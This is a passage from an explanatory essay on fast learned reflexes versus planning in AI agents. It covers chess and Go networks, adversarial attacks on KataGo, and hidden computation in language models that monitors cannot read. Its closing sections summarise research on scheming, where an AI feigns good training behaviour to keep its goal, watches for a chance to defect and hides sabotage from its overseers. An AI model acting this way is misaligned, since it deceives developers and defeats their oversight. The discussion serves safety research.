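number of circuits ≤ 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

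Each gate has two inputs and can be one of 16 types. Each of the 2g gate inputs, and the circuit's one output, can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits. Each circuit carries out only one plan, so covering all the plans requires at least as many circuits as plans. By this formula, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

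Ginsberg expected chess to be one of the hard cases, because moving one piece by one square can change the best move. Another hard case was a puzzle in which a robot stacks nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements, and the plan needs an action for each one.

David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) with Blockhead, a program that solved the fruitcake puzzle efficiently without classical planning. Ginsberg's formula counts arbitrary plans, in which the right action in one situation is unrelated to the right action in the next. Real problems usually have more structure. For example, a rule such as "first remove whatever is on top of the block you need" covers thousands of arrangements. Schoppers's defence also relied on this kind of structure.

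Neural networks can learn rules of this kind from examples, including rules that nobody knows how to write down. This answers Ginsberg's objection when the problem has enough structure and the training data reveal it. His formula still applies to every network on problems without such structure.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested distillation on chess, the game that Ginsberg had expected to be too irregular. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they collected 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 ms. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning would have taken one computer about 24 years.

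The largest network had 270 million parameters. Given a position and a possible move, it predicted Stockfish's estimate of the move's value. To play, it scored every legal move and chose the highest. Its training data contained about 57 estimates for every parameter, so it couldn't have stored them all as a table. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

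The network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People usually resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on and may benefit from a later mistake. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely, and ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

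The researchers also held a tournament among chess programs, some of which they tested both with and without search.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
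| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can replace a lot of search. But search still raised Leela's rating by 440 points, nearly as much as the 478 points it added to AlphaZero's rating. With gaps this large, either program would score more than 90% against its own value network. The comparison with Ruoss and colleagues' network is less exact, because the programs differ in their training and in how much game history they receive.

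Some of the network's weaknesses came from its input and training labels. Its input contained only the current position, so it couldn't detect that a move would repeat an earlier position and lead to a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions, several moves could receive the top score, and the network might switch between winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among those moves, so the network still relied on search in some positions.

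The network was also too slow for computer chess tournaments with limited computing power, because it was large and had to evaluate every legal move. The experiment therefore shows that a network can store much of what a search finds, but not that distillation saves time in chess. Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team described a network designed specifically for chess in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it outperformed their own network at a similar size with less computation. A version of Monroe's network with 240 million parameters found a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short had once played.

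A network like Ruoss and colleagues' gives the same answer whether it has a second or an hour. Ginsberg anticipated this limitation when he objected that approximate universal plans couldn't use extra time to improve their performance, though he accepted them for fast tasks such as video games. Nils Nilsson had suggested that one of the actions in the table should be to call a planner. GPT-Live's voice model does something similar when it hands a difficult request to a slower model.

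### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without a search program may still compute the consequences of its moves internally, because each layer can build on the results of the one before. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, a network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, one with 8 solved 79.5%, and one with 16 solved 81.3%, with no further gain at 32. The improvement with depth would fit the idea that layers carry out steps of a calculation, but deeper networks can do better for other reasons too.

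Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied Leela's network without search on puzzles with a single best line of play. Suppose that line is a queen sacrifice, a forced reply, and then checkmate by a rook on the square h8. If the network only recognised that the sacrifice looked good, h8 should have no special importance when it chooses the first move.

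The researchers tested this by activation patching. While the network processed one position, they replaced its internal numbers for a single square with numbers from a different position, then measured how much the odds of the correct first move fell. Replacing the numbers for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect. Cutting a single connection that carried information between such squares also sharply reduced those odds. These results show that the network used information about future moves to choose its current one.

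Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compared alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

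A network can look ahead and still not use the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles in which the correct move emerged in the network's middle layers, but the network ultimately output a different one. It concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead. Researchers who find a plan inside a network therefore still need to test whether the plan controls the output.

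Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made that check in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good, so the player has to think ahead. The researchers trained their agent on rewards alone and gave it no search program or model of the game's rules.

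The researchers trained simple programs called probes to predict facts about the future from the network's internal numbers, such as the direction in which the agent would later push a box. A successful probe shows that the network contains this information, but not that the agent uses it. The researchers therefore changed the internal numbers that represented the plan, and the agent's behaviour changed too. The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, following several routes at once.

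The Sokoban agent could also use extra computation to play better, and this ability appeared during training at the same time as its internal plans. Ginsberg had proposed distinguishing cognitive behaviour from other behaviour by whether it improves with extra mental effort. By that standard, the agent is more than a table of responses, although it has no separate planner.

A trained network can do some planning in a single pass. Leela's chess network, for example, takes later moves into account in some positions.

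### Language models without written reasoning

Recent language models can solve long problems without writing any reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this by the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The earlier models in the tests solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

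*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (September 2026) reports a broader test, covering 31 sets of short-answer tasks. It estimates how long a person would take on tasks that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, the usual calculation gave 2.5 hours, but this was highly uncertain because the model scored almost perfectly on ten of the sets. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed the model would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

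That guess is uncertain because the tasks are imaginary. One reader objected that the model might solve about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The single figure also doesn't show the large differences between tasks.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
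| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

In a chain of lookups, each lookup depends on the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra completed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, so it can perform at least ten dependent steps in its hidden computation. It did much worse at Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver may have to try a number, work out what follows, and undo it if it fails. People solve those puzzles in minutes, so how long a problem takes a person is a poor guide to how much sequential computation it requires.

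Text that contains no reasoning can also improve a model's answers. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question raised GPT-6 Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. A model processes its input in parallel, so the added numbers let it do more computation without many more sequential steps. On one task, however, even ten added numbers lowered the score.

### What a short deadline rules out

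Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) proposes measuring hidden sequential computation by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. In an ordinary language model, this depth depends mainly on the number of layers, because the last layer's result can affect the next token's early layers only through the token the model has written.

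Suppose a model has 100 layers and can write 6 tokens in 60 ms. It can work through 600 layers in sequence, but after every 100 it has to pass its result on through a single token. A looped model reuses its layers before writing each token. If it runs through them twice, it gets 200 layers of hidden computation per token, but each token takes about twice as long, so it writes only 3 tokens in 60 ms and still works through 600 layers in total.

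The idea that GPT-6 Astra works this way is speculation. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives looping and greater general ability as possible reasons why Astra's written reasoning reveals less than earlier models' did. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that a larger model would also do more hidden computation before each token.

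A 60 ms deadline therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can take and how much reasoning it can write down, but the model may still plan. In a chess position where seven moves of look-ahead fit into one pass, a fast answer may take those moves into account. Robots and cars are harder to assess, because the experiments on look-ahead described here used board games and puzzles. To find out whether a robot's fast network plans, researchers would need to change its internal representation of a future movement and see whether its next action changes. People monitoring the model can't read a plan that forms within a single pass, because the model doesn't write it down.

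## Do learned reflexes fail differently from planners?

Learned reflexes tend to fail when a situation or goal differs from those in their training, while planners tend to fail when they run out of time or rely on a wrong prediction. One system can fail in both ways, because most planners depend on trained networks. Searching longer corrects the flaws in those networks only slowly.

### Acting wrongly or acting too late

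Schneider and colleagues sorted agents' failures by whether a wrong move or a slow response caused them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to play *Snake* and *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. The games ran on a token clock like Wen and colleagues', with 400 tokens per step at the lowest time pressure and 50 at the highest.

Their method, real-time reasoning training, combines three techniques:

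- The model practises in games that keep running while it reasons, so its delays cost it points.
- It receives each new observation while it is still reasoning, instead of only after it has acted.
- Training begins with 1,600 tokens per step and gradually reduces this to the final number.

In *Snake* with 50 tokens per step, a model trained only in paused games scored 0.02 out of 1. Practice in live games raised the score to 0.55, observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. At 200 tokens per step, the observations raised the score much more, from 0.56 to 0.94.

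The table shows how often agents made logic errors and real-time errors in a *Frogger* task that none of them had practised, in which the frog has to cross the road and return to its starting square. The researchers define a logic error as a failure by action, such as moving the frog in front of a car that the model could see coming, and a real-time error as a failure by inaction, such as leaving the frog to be hit while the model is still reasoning.

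| Agent | Tokens per step | Failed by inaction | Failed by action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in paused games | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| | 200 | 92.0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Limited to a budget for each move | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| | 200 | 0% | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained against the clock | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| | 200 | 5.3% | 2.9% | 91.8% |
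| | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The budget-limited agent recorded no failures by inaction because the system cuts off its reasoning and makes it move within every step. Training under time limits produced some failures of both kinds but far more wins at high time pressure.

All three agents reason before they act, so the table isn't a pure test of reflexes. Some failures also don't fit neatly into one of the two categories. The fatal left turn in Pan and colleagues' *Snake* game, for example, involved both an action and a delay.

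Schneider and colleagues trained an agent to output moves without any reasoning, which was the closest thing to a learned reflex in these experiments. Time pressure hardly affected it, but its average reward was 28% lower on unseen tasks than on practised ones. The agents that reasoned lost at most 10%, so greater difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the drop. The researchers didn't report which mistakes the no-reasoning agent made.

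### Following a cue that no longer works

A network that copies demonstrations learns which actions went with which observations, but the demonstrations may not show which part of an observation mattered. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee. If the cup always stands next to a bowl during training, the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. It would then grasp the cup every time in training but reach for the wrong place once someone moves the bowl. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a fundamental problem for imitation learning.

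The problem also affects current robot models. In one task from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot packs a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the person packed one burger and then the fries. The models learned to treat a single burger on the table as the signal to pack the fries, whether or not they had already packed a burger.

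An agent's own last action can be a misleading cue too. People usually continue what they are doing, so in most demonstrations the previous action is a good predictor of the next one. An imitator trained on them may learn to repeat itself and keep driving when it should brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It should be worse at high command rates, because two commands 20 ms apart are nearly always similar. Anokin and colleagues also gave their networks a record of recent actions, but trained them with rewards, which fall if the agent copies itself at the wrong moment.

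But learning from rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent picks up the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin.

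More varied training made this failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere in a level. This remedy requires developers to know which cue to vary. In CoinRun the cue is obvious in hindsight, but a robot's camera images contain thousands of possible cues.

A planner can make the same mistake if it learns its goal from the same levels. It would then rate the end of the level highly and find an efficient route to the wrong place. Planning helps when the developer can state the goal directly, for example by giving the search the game's actual score.

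### Persisting after the goal changes

Psychologists use the devaluation test to separate planned actions from habits. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, either by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but no food arrives, so they can't learn anything new about the consequences of pressing. A rat that presses because it wants the pellet should now press much less, whereas a rat acting out of habit should carry on.

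After moderate practice at pressing a lever for pellets, rats pressed less once the pellets lost their appeal, but after extensive practice they pressed about as much as before. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this with two ways of choosing an action. A tree search follows the consequences from lever to pellet and then checks how much the pellet is worth. The other method stores a single value for pressing without recording which reward it came from, so the value stays the same when the pellet loses its appeal.

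In their model, the brain runs both methods and relies on whichever is more certain. The search makes better use of limited experience, so it is more reliable early in training. But every extra step of search adds error, while looking up a stored value doesn't. Habits should therefore take over for well-practised actions that are several steps away from the reward. The model also fits the finding that extensively trained rats still responded to devaluation when they had two different actions for two different foods, since they had less experience with each action.

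A fixed network that receives no description of its goal resembles the stored number. If the coin in CoinRun became harmful, the network would still run towards it until someone retrained it. Many robot models do receive a written instruction, so they can respond to a new goal if their training covered similar changes.

*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) tested whether deadlines bring out habits in people. Over four days, 22 participants practised pressing a particular key for each of four symbols, 4,000 times in all. They then had to learn a new rule that swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, they showed no sign of a habit, learning the new rule in about 44 attempts, compared with 40 after minimal practice.

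The participants then had to respond exactly on the last of four tones, and the symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1,200 ms before that tone.

| Time to prepare | Typical response to a swapped symbol |
|---|---|
| Under 300 ms | A guess |
| 300–600 ms | Often the old key |
| Longer | Increasingly the new key |

In the first 300 ms after an accurate response became possible, participants chose the old key 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice. Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the habitual response is ready first and the deliberate one replaces it later. A person who has to act between those two moments produces the old response despite knowing the new rule. A two-speed robot could fail in the same way if a new goal has reached its slow component but not its fast one.

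Time pressure doesn't bring out every kind of habit equally. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), two groups had the same six days of training and then took different tests. One group had to switch to a new response, and its habitual errors fell by 28 percentage points when people had more than 1.1 seconds to prepare instead of 0.2–0.5 seconds. The other group had to hold back a response whose reward had lost its value, and extra time didn't reduce that group's errors.

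Part of the difference may come from what people do by default. At the shortest preparation times, the second group also failed to respond on about a fifth of the trials in which the reward was still valuable. On a test of restraint, someone who runs out of time and does nothing looks like someone who has adapted to the new goal. When the researchers corrected for this, time pressure did increase habitual responding in that group, but much less than in the group that had to switch.

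Behaviour can also persist because the agent has already committed to it. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a theory in which habits join several actions, such as the steps of making tea, into one unit that runs automatically once the person starts. A robot executing an action chunk is similarly committed, but only until the next chunk arrives, whereas a learned habit recurs whenever its cue appears.

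### How planning goes wrong

A planner can fail because its plan is out of date by the time it acts, as when the agent hit a wall in Wen and colleagues' *Snake* game. Other failures would occur even if the environment paused while the agent planned.

The horizon effect occurs when a search stops at a fixed depth. Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead and is about to lose a bishop. It can give up a pawn to force a reply that delays the loss until the seventh move. The search no longer detects the loss, so the program counts the bishop as saved and ends up losing both pieces. Chess programs reduce this problem by searching further wherever captures are pending. A shorter latency budget makes it worse because it leaves less time for that extra search.

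Outside board games, a planner often has to learn its own simulator, known as a world model. It then searches for the actions with the best predicted result, but some actions look good only because the model is wrong about them. The more options the planner tries, the more likely it is to find one of these. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), a longer search lowered the predicted cost of the plans by a factor of 30 to 200 in three simulated tasks, but the plans' true success rates peaked early and then fell.

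| Task | Highest success rate | Success rate after the full search | Problems solved by an earlier plan but not the final one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 28% | 52% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 7% |

In the Wall task, the success rate peaked after only 11 rounds of search and had halved by the 60th. The simulated worlds didn't change during the search, so the extra search itself caused the decline.

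Limiting the planner to actions within the range of its training data helps only partly. It lowered the share of spoiled solutions in the Wall task from 52% to 37%, but in the Cube task the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that small prediction errors also build up over simulated steps. The paper's remedy is to run the planner, record the actual outcomes of its actions and train the model on them.

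Another safeguard is to search only near the action that a learned reflex would choose. *Back on Track* (2026) does this with robots and notes that the options must differ enough from the reflex to correct its mistakes, but that strange actions lead to situations that the world model predicts poorly. The method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Searching deeper can lead to worse choices even when the planner has a perfect model of the rules. Nau (1980) found an infinite class of artificial games in which looking further ahead made a program's decisions more random. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that this can also happen with the kind of search used in Go programs, which scores a move by averaging the values of the positions it has examined beyond that move.

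Suppose each player always has two moves, and a player who can win has only one move that keeps the win. The table compares winning and losing moves by the share of later positions that are winning.

| Further moves ahead | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
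| 5 | 69% | 66% | 3 |

The difference halves with every further move, so an average over many deep positions hardly distinguishes the two. In practice, the search concentrates on promising moves, which counteracts this. A parameter c sets how evenly the search spreads its effort, and Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof requires a very high value for a search of N positions:

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

For 1,000 positions, c would have to be at least 8,500, compared with a textbook value of about 1.4. The effect also appeared in their experiments on a range of these artificial games.

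According to earlier research, deeper search rarely does harm in real games, although it can in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Positions a move apart in a real game usually have similar values, which makes averages of values deep in the search more informative. Errors in a learned world model are therefore more likely than search depth itself to explain why a deployed robot does worse when it plans too far.

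### Does search repair a flawed network?

The Go program KataGo allows an unusually direct test, because researchers can attack its trained network with and without search. Like AlphaZero, KataGo uses the network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo by having it play many games against a fixed copy. When the opponent searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

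The attacker lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. An expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. This protected it against the original attacker, but not against attackers retrained on the improved network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also tested nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and then a different type of network, a vision transformer. All these defences failed against newly trained attackers.

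The table shows the attackers' win rates by visits per move. On each visit, the search follows one line of play and usually evaluates one new position. The December 2023 results come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | No search | 100% |
| | | 4,096 | 97% |
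| | | 1 million | 82% |
| | | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | "Atari" version of the ring | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped very slowly against the original attack. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%, and the 72% comes from just 50 games. Ten million visits took more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. At that rate, a 60 ms budget would allow fewer than 170 visits.

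The search helps so little because it relies on the flawed network to evaluate positions. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture. Unless the search reaches the capture, the network repeats the same error across thousands of positions.

Search can repair other weaknesses well. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), which reports experiments from the 1990s, tested weak backgammon networks, including one weakened further with added random noise. The search played out many games from each position and chose the move with the best average result. With this search, the weak networks played about as well as TD-Gammon, a strong program of the time, did without looking ahead. Random errors in different positions tend to cancel out in an average, but KataGo's error about rings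 was in the same direction every time.

Search can sometimes stop an attack on Go programs too. Giving the network eight times as many visits reduced the "atari" attack's win rate from 81% to 4%. One reader of *Beyond the Board* compared this attack to the horizon effect, suggesting that the collapse lies slightly too many moves ahead for the network to recognise. If so, a moderately deeper search would reach it. But even with 65,536 visits, the same network lost 42% of its games to another attacker.

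Evidence from a card game also suggests that search makes programs harder to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The paper attributes the difference to search, although the test was run only once for each agent.

Each attacker in the Go experiments trained against a particular program, so the win rates of different programs aren't directly comparable. Deliberate attacks are also a worst case, and these networks rarely build such rings in ordinary games. The results matter most for systems with opponents, such as trading programs. A robot is less likely to meet someone who has spent months looking for its weak spot, but it may encounter a situation that exposes it by accident.

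### Failures at the handover

A two-speed system also has to decide which component acts, and it can get this wrong even if both components work properly. Researchers usually report how well the whole system performs, so there is little evidence about how often this decision causes a failure.

One danger is that the fast component never triggers planning. Daw and colleagues' rule of relying on the more certain method works only if each method's certainty is accurate. If KataGo had searched only when its network's confidence was low, it would often not have started searching until one move before the capture. A fixed rule, such as always searching before an action that the agent can't undo, doesn't depend on the network's confidence, but it also takes time on easy decisions.

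People may make part of this decision in advance. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had 600 ms to respond. A model of their choices suggested that at least half of the participants adjusted the strength of a practised habit depending on whether it suited the current task.

The system also needs a safe default while control passes from one component to another. The Uber car in Tempe had none during its one-second wait. One component can also misinterpret another's output, as happened when LiveAnswer's spoken answers contained contradictions.

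*AlphaDefect* (2026), a program that plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, runs its search in a copy of the game for some characters. If the copy doesn't match the real game, the program ignores the search and plays the move its network rates highest. This prevents it from following a plan made for the wrong situation, but it must then rely on the network alone.

Returning control to the learned reflex can also be risky. The planner in *Back on Track* does this after executing the first few actions of its plan. If the robot is still in an unfamiliar situation, the reflex may repeat the mistake that the planner has just corrected. Executing more of the plan would take the robot further from trouble, but the later actions would be based on older observations.

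### An experiment to tell the failures apart

None of these experiments varies the clock, the cues, the goal and the amount of search in the same game, but a version of CoinRun could. Researchers would train one network with the coin always at the end of the level and use it in three agents. The first would act on the network's output alone. The second would use the network to suggest moves for a search that uses the game's exact rules, and the third would search with a learned world model instead. Both searches would use the game's actual score, so neither agent would have to infer the goal. The researchers would then change one of the four factors at a time. If the explanations above are right, the agents should behave roughly as follows.

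| Change | Network alone | Search with exact rules | Search with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock speeds up | Little change | More failures by inaction and more stale plans | The same |
| The coin moves | Often misses it | Finds it if it is within the search's reach | Finds it if the model predicts the new layout correctly |
| The coin becomes harmful | Still runs into it | Avoids it | Avoids it if the model predicts contact correctly |
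| More planning time in a paused game | No change | Usually improves | May improve and then get worse |

The network alone might do better than this if it looks ahead internally, as some chess networks do. A fourth agent could search with the exact rules but use the network to evaluate each position, as KataGo does. If this agent still missed the moved coin after a long search in a paused game, the cause would be the network's learned goal, not a lack of time.

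The test with a harmful coin should also require a new action, such as fetching a key from somewhere else. Otherwise, an agent that ran out of time and stood still would avoid the coin by accident, much as Rafei and colleagues' participants may have done when they had too little time to respond.

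## Does more thinking time make an agent's behaviour safer?

More thinking time often helps a language model follow clear rules when someone tries to trick it into breaking them. It can also cause mistakes on easy questions, and researchers know little about how it affects a model's goals. In nearly all the relevant experiments, the model's surroundings don't change while it thinks, so the results don't measure any harm from the delay itself.

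### What "more thinking" can mean

Suppose a customer-service agent makes fewer harmful mistakes after an upgrade that lets it "think more". The upgrade may have given the same model more time for each answer, switched to a model trained to reason, or let the agent take more actions, such as checking a customer's records before it replies. Only an improvement from extra time would be a reason to lengthen the latency budget. A gain from training might survive under the old budget, and whether a gain from checking records would survive depends on the speed of the database.

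Some products make several of these changes at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), asking GPT-5 to "think hard about this" could make the system switch to a different model. Research terms can also blur the distinction. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts both reasoning steps and tool calls as test-time compute, the computation spent on a decision after training.

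An effort setting may not control how long a model thinks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that in two open-weight models the setting capped the length of reasoning but didn't control how the model used it. If a model rarely reaches the cap, comparing two settings may show no difference even if longer reasoning would have helped.

### Why a time limit might discourage learned planning

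A time limit during training can affect what kind of system it produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal (a mesa-optimiser). Such a network acquires whatever goal led to good results in training, which may not be the goal its developer intended, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

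Their argument compares two ways to find good actions. Training can prepare them in advance, or the network can work them out when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining options. The total work that goes into each situation is

total = (P − f(x)) / N + x

- P is the amount of work that training can do.
- x is the work that the network does itself in each situation.
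- f(x) is the training work it takes to produce a network that can do this.
- N is the number of situations that each need a different solution.

Training must divide its remaining work among all N situations, while the network can use all of x on the current one. Suppose P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is 20x.

| Network's own work (x) | Total with 10 situations | Total with 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
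| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 95 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

With 10 situations, the best network to train is one with every answer prepared in advance, but with 100 it is one that plans as much as possible. If a latency budget limits the network to 5 bits, however, planning raises the total only from 10 to 14, so there is much less advantage in training a planner.

This is a toy model, but it supports the hypothesis that penalising slow computation in training would favour learned reflexes over learned planning. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered dangerous mesa-optimisers a problem for future systems. Bush and colleagues have since studied a Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan from rewards alone, though nothing suggests that it had the wrong goal.

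### A faster planner may have a cruder goal

Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it could also worsen the goals of any planner that training does produce. Working out what the developer wants takes computation, and pursuing a simpler goal leaves more time for planning. Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to collect as much dust as possible. If the easiest way to do this in training is to clean the floor, the robot will do a good job there, but in a home with potted plants it might vacuum up the soil.

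Giving a system more time after training can also expose a bad goal. Suppose a system could achieve its goal through either a simple strategy that its developer would welcome or a complicated one that would do damage. If the system never has time to find the complicated strategy during training, it will seem well behaved until someone lets it run for longer. A developer who lengthens an agent's latency budget after release should therefore repeat the safety tests with the new budget.

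### Does scheming take too long?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a more specific danger called scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed system that was somewhat more capable than people and understood its own situation.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an agent on a small grid. Its developer wants it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B on the first trip, training changes its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on both training trips, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the remaining three.

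A scheming system has to do some reasoning that an honest one can skip:

- It has to work out that performing well in training serves its own goal.
- It has to keep checking whether it could stop cooperating and succeed, without falling into a trap that its developers have set.
- If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught and keep its story consistent.

Scheming takes time away from the task, so a schemer should perform slightly worse than an honest system with the same resources. Training under time pressure should increase that disadvantage.

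However, the extra reasoning may be very short. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them, or 0.1% of its computation, to decide to perform well for its own reasons. Scheming might also have a small advantage, because many different goals could lead to it and training could settle on a very simple one. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of the network's parameters. On these figures the disadvantage outweighs the advantage, but Carlsmith accepts that both could be too small to affect the outcome of training.

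With a short latency budget, the extra steps would take up a larger share of the model's sequential computation. In the earlier example of a 100-layer model that writes six tokens in 60 ms, a decision to scheme that took ten layers would use 1.7% of the sequential computation, or 10% if the model repeated it for every token. But the model might store the conclusion that it should cooperate for now and never have to work it out again.

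Carlsmith expects checking for opportunities to take more reasoning than the initial decision, especially if developers monitor the system closely and set convincing traps. A system may miss its chance if it checks too rarely, and will do worse at its task if it checks too often. But Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that on a complex task, this extra reasoning could be small compared with what the task itself requires. A system much more capable than its overseers might also be able to deceive them easily.

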